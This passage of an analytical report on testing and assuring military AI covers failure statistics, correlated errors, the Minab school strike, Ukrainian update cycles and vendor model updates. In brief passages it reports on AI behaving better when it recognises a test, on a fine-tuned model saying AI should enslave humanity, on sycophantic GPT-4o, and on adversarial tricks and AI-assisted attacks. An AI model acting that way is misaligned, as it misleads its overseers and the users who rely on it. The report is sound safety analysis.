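But an official can make an informed decision to accept a risk only if somebody has assessed it. The same strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and Kane and Chaudhry report that it created a board that can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law. MIL-STD-882E advises treating insufficient evidence about software as a risk in itself. An official who follows that advice could still approve a model after 30 days, but would have to record the lack of evidence as part of the risk.

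### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 300. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 470 trials in total to make the same claim.

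| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels, which engineers use to rate protective systems, as an example of a proper threshold. The lowest level allows a system to fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. Testing alone would require 30 trials without a failure for the lowest level and 30,000 for the highest.

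MIL-STD-882E's threshold of one in a million is much harder to demonstrate. It takes three million trials, and someone has to know the right answer for each one. If each check takes a minute, one person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. To finish within the Pentagon's 30 days, a team would have to check 100,000 trials a day.

Real operations don't provide enough trials either. In the campaign against Iran, Claude and Maven helped US Central Command generate roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kane and Chaudhry, that was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Even if AI had helped choose every target and every choice had been right, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3/13,000, or about one in 4,300, which would still leave the risk at "serious".

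### The precedent of self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same formula, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

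That is the easy case, in which nobody dies. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet of a hundred would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before they release a car. They recommended adding simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

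Ten years later, Waymo's driverless taxis have covered 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million of its miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

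These figures are good evidence that the cars crash and injure people less often, which counts in favour of commercial practice. They don't settle the question of deaths, because 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo gathered most of this evidence after release, by putting cars on the road in a few cities and watching what happened.

It could do that because next year's traffic in Phoenix will be much like this year's and hardly anyone is trying to make the cars crash, but an army can't count on either condition.

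### When the enemy chooses the trials

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a representative sample of what the system will face in use, so it bounds only the average error rate, not the worst case an enemy looks for.

The same arithmetic can favour the enemy. Suppose each new trick, such as an odd paint scheme or a tarpaulin hung at an angle, has a 1% chance of fooling a detector. An enemy that tries 300 unrelated tricks has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use every time. A detector with this 1% weakness can pass all 300 of the tester's trials and still be fooled by one of the enemy's 300 tricks.

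Two things slow the enemy's search for a trick that works. The enemy needs feedback, but a crew that survives the night may not know whether the tarpaulin saved it or the drone flew elsewhere. Tricks also resemble each other, so 300 variations on a tarpaulin amount to far fewer than 300 separate attempts. However, the enemy doesn't have to try tricks at random.

Even without an adversary, a test may not represent deployment if the model can tell it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be undergoing a test. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even three million trials without a failure would be poor evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

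### One flaw and a thousand targets

Correlated failure occurs when many units fail together because they share one flaw. The example below uses two hypothetical systems that each select 1,000 targets in a day. The rates illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for Maven or any other real system.

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Each target has its own 1% chance of being wrong | There is a 1% chance each day that every target is wrong |
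| Average errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no errors | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| A bad day | 17 or 18 errors | 1,000 errors |

An error budget based on the average would treat these systems as equal. Google itself warns that a constant low rate of failures and an occasional complete outage can produce the same number of errors but do very different amounts of damage.

Khlaaf and Myers West explain that risk analysts now use two terms from Starr's work: individual risk, which is one person's annual chance of dying, and societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. Someone who lives next to one of the 1,000 targets faces the same 1% chance of a wrong strike under either system. The societal risk is far higher with the shared flaw, because the system could destroy 1,000 wrong buildings in one day and perhaps bring another country into the war.

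Ordinary testing is also much worse at finding a shared flaw than at finding independent errors. If a tester runs 300 trials in one day, the system with independent errors has a 5% chance of passing them all, while the system with the shared flaw has a 99% chance. All 300 trials test the same day's conditions, so the tester would need to test on about 300 separate days to have the same chance of catching the shared flaw.

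Commercial models are prone to shared flaws because every copy has the same weights. If one copy mistakes a certain kind of water tanker for a missile launcher, they all do. A thousand human analysts will also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one at the same time, unless they have read the same faulty intelligence report. A trick that fools one copy will usually fool the others, so an enemy who finds a rare error can trigger it across the whole front.

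Staged release could help here, if a military checked the first few strikes before it continued. Whether this works depends on how quickly someone can tell that a strike was wrong. At 1,000 strikes a day, a six-hour check would finish after another 250 strikes.

In 1991 a software timing error caused a battery of Patriot, the American air defence system, to miss an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriot batteries failed in the opposite way, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killing three allied airmen. CNAS, which recounts both cases, writes that incidents like these led to decades of investment in testing. That testing has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace the rules it follows, but a neural network has no such list of rules.

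The Patriot deaths also show why a single failure rate isn't enough. A battery that engages more readily will miss fewer missiles but threaten more friendly aircraft, so a threshold for such a system has to limit both kinds of error.

### War already accepts loss

Armies routinely do things that will get some of their own people killed, so a threshold of one death in a million uses may seem absurd in war. MIL-STD-882E lets an official accept a high risk if the mission justifies it. Wartime may well justify a much looser threshold than peacetime.

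A military deployment still needs a failure threshold. A commander who accepts ten wrong strikes in 1,000 for the sake of speed has not necessarily accepted a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be wrong. The system also puts both troops and civilians at risk. The standard gives a formal say to a representative of the troops who will use the system, but nobody has that role for civilians who live near a target. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that any military threshold comply with the laws of war, which protect those civilians.

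### The comparison with human error

Defenders of military AI can reply that people make mistakes too. If analysts wrongly identify 5% of targets and a model wrongly identifies 3%, then rejecting the model because its error rate is above one in a million leads to more wrong strikes.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold, for three main reasons. They argue that safety concerns the harm a system does while pursuing its purpose, not how well it achieves that purpose. AI's failures also differ unpredictably from human ones. And they point out that Starr and others didn't measure technologies against human error, because human labour couldn't replace something like a reactor.

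Some of this argument is weak. In target identification, doing the job badly is often the same event as causing harm, as when a model mistakes a bus carrying passengers for a launcher. People can also do this job, and did it for decades, so the reason for leaving them out of a reactor's safety analysis doesn't apply. Even Starr's limit for nuclear power was a comparison, set at the level of the everyday risks that people already accept.

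The argument that models and analysts fail differently is much better, but it supports comparing them more fully rather than not comparing them. A model that is wrong on 3% of targets might still be more dangerous than analysts who are wrong on 5%, if its errors all come on the same day or an enemy can cause them at will. A fair test would compare worst days as well as averages, and would have someone try to deceive both the model and the analysts.

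Such a test would take more work than testing the model alone. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known, but pointed out that uncertainty about it would increase the required mileage. They also noted that the rate changes over time, since American road deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. The military knows far less about its analysts than the government knows about drivers. Maven's team had no baseline for human performance when it began, so anyone who claims that a targeting model outperforms analysts first needs to measure how well the analysts perform.

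### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Paddock count it as a serious error to reject a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver, because people will die in crashes that the car would have avoided. The same applies to weapons. An air defence system might stop 80 of 100 incoming missiles, each of which would have killed five people, but also shoot down a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. It would save 400 lives and kill two people. Withholding it until testers had shown that the chance of such accidents was less than one in a million would be a terrible decision.

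Those numbers are invented, but the Patriot cases have the same structure. Without the Patriot batteries, the three airmen would have lived, and the soldiers at Dhahran would have had no protection from that Scud, although they might have taken shelter if they hadn't been trusting a battery to stop it. Judging whether an imperfect defence is worth having therefore requires counting the missiles it stopped as well as both kinds of failure.

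This argument is harder to make for a model that suggests targets. The benefit of an intercepted missile is fairly clear, while the benefit of a faster target list depends on what the extra targets were and whether slower methods would have found them in time. A delay could lead to many deaths if the targets were missile launchers about to fire, but would do very little harm if they were empty warehouses. Kane and Chaudhry's figures for Iran cover targets and strikes, not mistakes or lives saved, so they can't show whether the extra speed was worth the risk.

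## Learning from failure while an adversary adapts

Nobody can say in advance whether a faster but imperfect targeting model will prevent more deaths than it causes. Software companies handle this kind of uncertainty by releasing a product, watching how it fails and fixing it. The same cycle can make a military system safer, but only under certain conditions, most of which an enemy can interfere with.

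### When releasing and fixing works

The cycle makes a system safer if:

1. Failures are affordable, so users can absorb the ones that happen before the repair.
2. Failures are visible to somebody who can act on them.
3. An investigator can trace each failure to a cause that somebody can change.
4. The repair arrives before the same failure has happened many more times.
5. The repair stays valid, instead of working for a week until the adversary gets round it.

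Whether failures are tolerable depends partly on how quickly the vendor can fix their cause. If a fault does harm h each time, occurs k times a day and takes d days to find and fix, the total harm before the repair is h × k × d. A vendor can take weeks to fix a trivial fault, but if each failure kills people, even a one-day repair may be too slow.

### Spam and card fraud

Spam is cheap, visible and easy to trace, and a vendor can retrain its filter the same day. Card fraud is harder for banks to detect because a successful fraud pays much more than a successful spam email. Thieves often try small purchases first to learn which stolen cards work and what the bank's model lets through.

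Suppose thieves discover that a bank rarely checks petrol purchases under $50. They make 500 purchases a day at $40 each, and the bank takes four days to notice. The bank refunds the loss of $40 × 500 × 4 = $80,000. Cardholders report the failures by disputing charges, and an analyst can find the pattern from the time, place and amount of each disputed charge.

The repair won't last, because thieves who can no longer buy petrol will try gift cards. The bank can tolerate this indefinitely, since each round costs it little and uses up the thieves' time and stolen cards. A short-lived fix is a much more serious problem if every new round starts with people dying.

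Even banks don't see all their mistakes. They learn about the fraud they let through more reliably than about the customers they wrongly refuse. When a bank blocks a purchase, it may never find out whether the purchase was honest, because some customers just pay with another card.

### Targets and advice to commanders

Military AI meets fewer of the conditions, though how many depends on what people do with its output.

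| | Spam and card fraud | Target identification | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable? | Yes | Only if someone catches the mistake before a strike | Depends on the decision |
| Visible? | Usually within days | Wrong strikes sometimes, missed targets rarely | Rarely |
| Traceable? | Usually | Hard if the enemy may be deceiving the sensors | Hard, because the model is one input among many |
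| Repaired in time? | Usually | Possible with fresh images and a slow enough tempo | Possible for a fault that someone has identified |
| Does the repair last? | Until the adversary adapts | Until the adversary adapts | Longer for honest errors than for planted information |

A drone that hits a burned-out truck may send back video of an explosion, which looks like success. A detector that misses a launcher under a net produces no record of the mistake. If a detector suddenly finds fewer launchers, its developers have to work out whether the enemy moved them, hid them or tampered with the training data.

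Mistaken detections that an analyst rejects before anyone fires are the nearest military equivalent of a spam report, because a trained person supplies the right label and nobody gets hurt. But analysts need time to review detections, and somebody has to pass their corrections back to the developers.

Decision support helps a commander choose what to do. In Iran, the Maven Smart System identified which American unit was best placed to strike a target and generated plans specifying the munitions and direction of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If a commander follows a mediocre plan and it succeeds, nobody learns that a better one existed.

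Commanders can easily count the targets they have struck, but that count is poor feedback on whether the plans were good. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November.

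One recent failure of decision support was nearly ideal for learning. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Aircraft were already airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

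The account relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. If it is accurate, the failure hurt nobody, somebody noticed it, and investigators could trace it to one analyst's questions. Spreading the lesson is difficult because military and intelligence organisations, CNN found, use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. Each organisation may have to learn separately, whereas a spam-filter vendor can protect every customer with one update.

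The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. They can hardly learn this without a record of when the recommendations were wrong.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

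The most detailed account of the cause comes from a September Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven.

American databases had listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard site for years. By 2017, walls apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Maven then processed the old record with many others and recommended the site as a target for the first day.

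Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Claude's role in this strike is unknown. Central Command was using the Anthropic model through Maven during the campaign, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, it had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

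#### Who could see the failure

Some people inside the Pentagon knew within hours that American missiles were responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources, and an official told the Associated Press (2026) much the same. But people who might have used the lesson couldn't get the details. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, describes the usual procedure. Analysts first establish whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged, which they had done within a week. The Defense Intelligence Agency then normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review.

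An independent investigator interviewed the service members involved, but Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the results so that only a handful of officers could see them. Other officers were still choosing targets in Iran. A US official disputed the implied criticism, saying the investigation replaced the usual review because the case needed someone independent of every agency involved in the strike. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years.

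That could justify taking a long time to assign blame, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping practical warnings from officers who needed them. Civil aviation deals with this conflict by separating safety investigations from inquiries into blame, so airlines can fix a fault before anyone has settled who is responsible.

The sources suspected a less respectable motive: officials had learned from an earlier review that examining a strike closely was risky for them. A year before, the Defense Intelligence Agency had carried out the same kind of review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Its findings contradicted President Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job.

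The investigator submitted an initial report in April. The opening campaign lasted 38 days, so its 13,000 strikes were over or nearly over before the report could have changed anything.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26, O'Connor reported, although lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) described a plan to withhold them until after the November 3 midterm elections. According to Common Dreams, senators had also asked for a plan with specific corrective actions. Such a plan matters more for preventing another Minab than the finding of fault.

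#### What caused it

Press accounts disagree about how much to blame AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old satellite photos with new ones. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

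If somebody had corrected the record in 2019, the compound would probably never have reached the target list. Analysts working from the same bad record without Maven could easily have made the same mistake. But Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and working more slowly might have given someone time to look at a new photo. None of these accounts describes a model misreading an image. Any contribution from AI probably came through speed and misplaced trust, which a test of the model's accuracy would not have measured.

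Staffing also mattered. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and across the department such teams had lost about 90% of their staff. No one from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

#### The repair

Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The commercial cycle of learning from failure worked as intended here, but it began with the deaths of more than 100 children. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also hope for automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, which would probably have flagged this school.

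The new features are worth having, but they don't address everything that went wrong. Commanders who bypassed the old warnings can bypass new ones. Users who wrongly trusted Maven to catch stale records may trust it even more now that it sometimes catches them.

Iran did nothing to cause the mistake, as far as anyone has reported, so Minab shows how badly an army can learn from a failure even when no adversary interferes. An enemy that knew about the new checks could try to exploit them. For example, if a school on Google Maps keeps a site off the target list, the enemy could add a fake school to the map beside its barracks. Once enemies do that, analysts will start to doubt the real schools too.

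Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. This is easier to solve than most problems in military AI, since buyers can ask for those features.

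### Ukraine's faster cycle

Everything so far counts against learning on the battlefield. The best case for it comes from Ukraine, where an army that waits for a finished product gets one the enemy has already learned to defeat.

Reported intervals are rough but short. Sofia and colleagues write that rapid software changes can influence battlefield outcomes within months. The Excalibur shell lost most of its accuracy in six weeks by one account and in some months by another. But European armies have traditionally taken 10 to 20 years to acquire a system. Even AGILE, the European Union's new fund for fielding technology quickly, aims to get it to troops within one to three years.

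A simple model shows why these intervals matter. Suppose a weapon works until the enemy finds a countermeasure, which takes a days, and then fails until its developers deliver a repair, which takes r days. If the contest continues in this way, the share of time in which the weapon works is:

a / (a + r)

If the enemy needs six weeks, or 42 days, the results are:

| Time to deliver a repair | Share of time the weapon works |
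|---|---|
| One week | 86% |
| Three months | 32% |
| One year | 10% |
| Three years | 4% |

Real weapons lose accuracy gradually, and some repairs last longer than others, but a developer who takes three years would still be too slow under any plausible assumptions. A weapon that passed every test but can't change will soon be useless against an enemy that adapts, so a long assurance process that slows changes can leave soldiers worse off.

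Ukrainian developers can get recent footage from the front and talk to the soldiers who fly the drones. If a drone drifts off course, its operator may be able to describe the jamming, send a recording, and try the developers' new version on the next flight. An American vendor whose model runs on a closed military network may not even see the logs.

Ukraine also offers this access to foreign companies. Brave1, a government-backed defence technology accelerator, runs a programme called Test in Ukraine, which gives them real-time performance data and feedback from combat. Its head has said that "there's no need to wait months for testing permits". Sullivan (2026), in the Lawfare article *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when a product fails, and considers such a programme unthinkable in civilian life.

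Ukrainians are harmed when the drones fail, but having fewer drones would also harm them. Ukraine is already under attack, and its government chose to run the programme. Doctors make a similar allowance when they let dying patients try experimental drugs. The comparison is weakest for civilians near the front, who may never have heard of the product.

The cycle works best for failures that meet most of the five conditions. A drone that loses its signal and crashes in a field costs some money, its operator sees it happen, and the cause is often jamming. Recognising targets is harder to improve, because quick updates don't help much when the camera can't see the target. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian weapon maker quoted earlier, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are still camouflaged.

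### When delay is the larger risk

The same model can estimate how much testing reduces the share of time in which the weapon works. Suppose developers can write a repair in a week, and testers want another week to check it. If the enemy needs 42 days to adapt, the extra week reduces that share from 86% to 75%. A month of testing instead of a week would reduce it to about 53%. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the harm an untested repair could do.

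The main danger of a navigation update is that the drone misses, which also happens while soldiers wait for the repair, so releasing it quickly is usually sensible. But an update that changes what the drone counts as a tank could make it attack a tractor, a failure that waiting would not have caused, so a week's testing may be well worth losing 11 points of availability. Developers could also release the navigation update first and keep the old target recogniser until testers finish checking the new one.

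The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy applies the argument about delay to AI adoption in general, which is a much broader claim than the Ukrainian evidence supports. Ukraine has to respond to changes Russia makes, whereas the United States chose when to start its war with Iran. Some targets on the first day were fleeting, such as the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but a walled compound could not move. Taking another week to check it would probably have sacrificed very little, and a proper check would have revealed the school.

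The argument from delay is therefore strong for a drone that jamming has made useless and weak for a building that has stood in one place for ten years. A commander can apply different rules to the two cases on the same day.

### Attackers with AI agents

AI can also help adversaries find weaknesses faster. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

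This is bad for organisations that are slow to install repairs. In the model, if AI halves the enemy's 42 days to 21, the share falls from 86% to 75% for a developer who repairs in a week, and from 32% to 19% for one who takes three months. But defenders also have agents, and the share depends on the ratio between the two speeds. If AI also halves the first developer's repair time, the share returns to 86%.

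Old repairs still work against familiar attacks, because a patched flaw stays patched however many times an agent tries it. That statement is about computer networks, though, and an agent can't do physical work such as hanging camouflage netting. On the battlefield, agents will probably have the greatest effect where the work is already digital, such as searching for inputs that fool a model or gathering intelligence. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to build software that tracked American naval positions from public information. The actor had also used Claude to research vulnerabilities in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems.

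### Whether armies get the feedback that companies do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually because institutions are cautious, regulators intervene and new systems are expensive to integrate. They treat the military as an exception that needs its own analysis. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point writing in a personal capacity, attempts that analysis. He argues that military institutions weaken, and sometimes reverse, the feedback that constrains civilian technology.

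He argues that competition with other states rewards early adoption, even when nobody knows how well a system works. A hospital that adopts an untested tool risks being sued, but under the Pentagon's strategy, exercises that don't use AI enough can lose funding. He calls this inverted feedback because it punishes caution.

Armies also pass the consequences of failure to others. Taxpayers fund the failed projects, and civilians on the battlefield suffer even when a system works. Sullivan gives the example of Gaza, where Israeli AI tools raised the number of targets identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law requires armies to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so even if every target were lawful, many more targets could mean many more civilian deaths without any violation. Error reports would not record those deaths, because the army would not count them as failures.

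Finally, mistakes are harder to discover in war than in commercial use, because the truth about a target is often hard to establish and classification keeps outsiders from checking. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge can notice, and when a hiring tool discriminates, applicants can sue. Military researchers found that misidentification caused about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012. They also found that confirmation bias, which makes an analyst who expects to see a military base likely to see one, was a recurring problem.

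Sullivan published the article in March, before most of the reporting on Minab, and later events support his point about secrecy. The public knows about the stale record and the missed note because officials talked to journalists. A UN fact-finding mission investigated the strike and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, but the mission can't make Central Command share its interviews with the officers who choose targets.

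His account of incentives is less complete. Bad weapons have severe consequences in war, and soldiers whose drones don't fly have every reason to complain, so Ukrainian developers probably get faster and more honest feedback than most software companies. Companies also shift harm onto others and race their competitors, which makes his comparison a little flattering to the civilian side. He treats the Pentagon's contracts with four rival AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, as a sign that failure matters little to it. But a careful customer would also buy from several vendors if it worried that one model might have a hidden flaw.

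These objections narrow the argument but don't defeat it. An army gets strong feedback when its weapons miss the enemy, because its own soldiers suffer. It gets less when they hit the wrong people, because the victims are usually on the other side and have no way to report the error. A targeting system that improves only in response to its users' complaints will therefore improve faster at finding targets than at avoiding schools and other civilian sites.

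Sullivan wants lawyers and reviewers to be involved earlier, during design, and wants oversight that can work in secret. Armies could also collect the missing feedback more reliably without publishing anything. The Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without waiting for Central Command to ask. If such a review were automatic after every strike that may have killed civilians, a command couldn't avoid one by failing to order it.

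## Model updates made by the vendor

After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir updated Maven so that it re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The update changed the product for everyone who used it afterwards, probably for the better. Commercial assurance depends on such repairs and assumes that the vendor can ship them on its own schedule, that they reach every user, and that the new version suits each user at least as well as the old one. In military use, any of these assumptions can fail, and an update that fixes one fault can also put months of test results out of date.

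### What an update can change

A vendor can change an AI product's behaviour in several ways besides replacing the model's weights.

| What the vendor changes | What a user may notice |
|---|---|
| Weights | Almost anything, including changes unrelated to the reason for the update |
| Standing instructions, the text the model reads before every conversation | Different tone or length, and sometimes worse answers |
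| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers | Faster answers that are weaker on hard problems |
| Filters on what goes in or comes out | New refusals, or protection against a new attack |
| Serving software, which runs the model on the vendor's computers | Garbled text, lost context or uneven quality |
| Connected tools, such as a search index or a map database | Different facts from the same model |

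A customer's control over model updates depends on where the model runs. With a hosted service, the vendor can change anything it runs at any time, and the customer may not find out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that providers update models without changing their names.

Version pinning means keeping one fixed model version in use until the user approves a change. A pin on a dated version fixes the weights, but it may leave the vendor free to change the filters or the serving software. It also lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the old version running. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated snapshots for just a few months, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*

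A military can also run its own copy of the model on an isolated network. The model then stays the same until somebody installs a new version, so the vendor can't change it by accident or repair it quickly. The system as a whole can still change, because analysts add records to the connected databases every day.

### Evidence about one configuration

A test result describes only the configuration tested, which includes the model's weights, instructions, settings, filters, software and tools. If a model scores 95% on Monday and the vendor changes a filter on Tuesday, applying that score to the new configuration requires an argument that the change doesn't affect performance on the task.

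For ordinary software, an engineer can often make that argument by showing which functions use the changed lines of code, but nobody can do this for new weights. Kaplan cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to say, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. In others, training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

Kaplan's own experiment shows that a change of settings can matter too. He trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how far their answers to unrelated questions shifted. One of the models can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers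 as the share of harmful advice rose. A buyer who tests a model with reasoning on, then turns it off in the field to save time, could miss a serious problem. The models were small and Kaplan damaged them deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a vendor's routine update has this effect.

AI agents can also drift from the tested configuration without a vendor update. Richard and colleagues note that an agent may choose its own sources and tools while it runs, and that operators may add subordinate agents after certification. They propose setting conditions under which the evidence expires, instead of relying on the vendor to announce a change.

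### Updates that changed behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of a changing model, compared how well the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell whether a number was prime. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's answers also shrank from an average of 638 characters to about four, because the June version ignored an instruction to think step by step.

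An earlier draft used 500 prime numbers and found that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, the figures in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. They also criticised a coding test that failed the June version for adding text around its code, without checking whether the code was correct.

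The balanced set of 1,000 numbers only partly answers their first objection. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range that Chen and colleagues used are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only those as composite and called everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version. The fall in GPT-4's score may therefore be weak evidence about its mathematical ability, although the matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

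Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in a model's behaviour can harm the people who rely on it as much as a loss of ability can, since instructions that worked in March may stop working in June.

More recently, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found an improvement in how ChatGPT-5 responded to simulated users in long conversations on subjects such as conspiracy theories. In August 2025 it showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, under the same name, the ratio was about the reverse. The comparison used only 14 prompts, and the August results came from another benchmark's earlier run, so the cause is uncertain. If the model did improve this much, a buyer relying on the August results would have been as misinformed by October as one whose model had got worse.

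#### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

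The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

The recovery was fast, but the trial is worrying for anyone buying decision support. A commander may also prefer a model that agrees with the plan, so users' approval is weak evidence that a model's advice is good.

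#### Faults outside the weights

Claude's answers deteriorated between early August and early September 2025 because of three infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that complaints had at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, so a buyer may test Claude on different equipment from the equipment that runs their later work.

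Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

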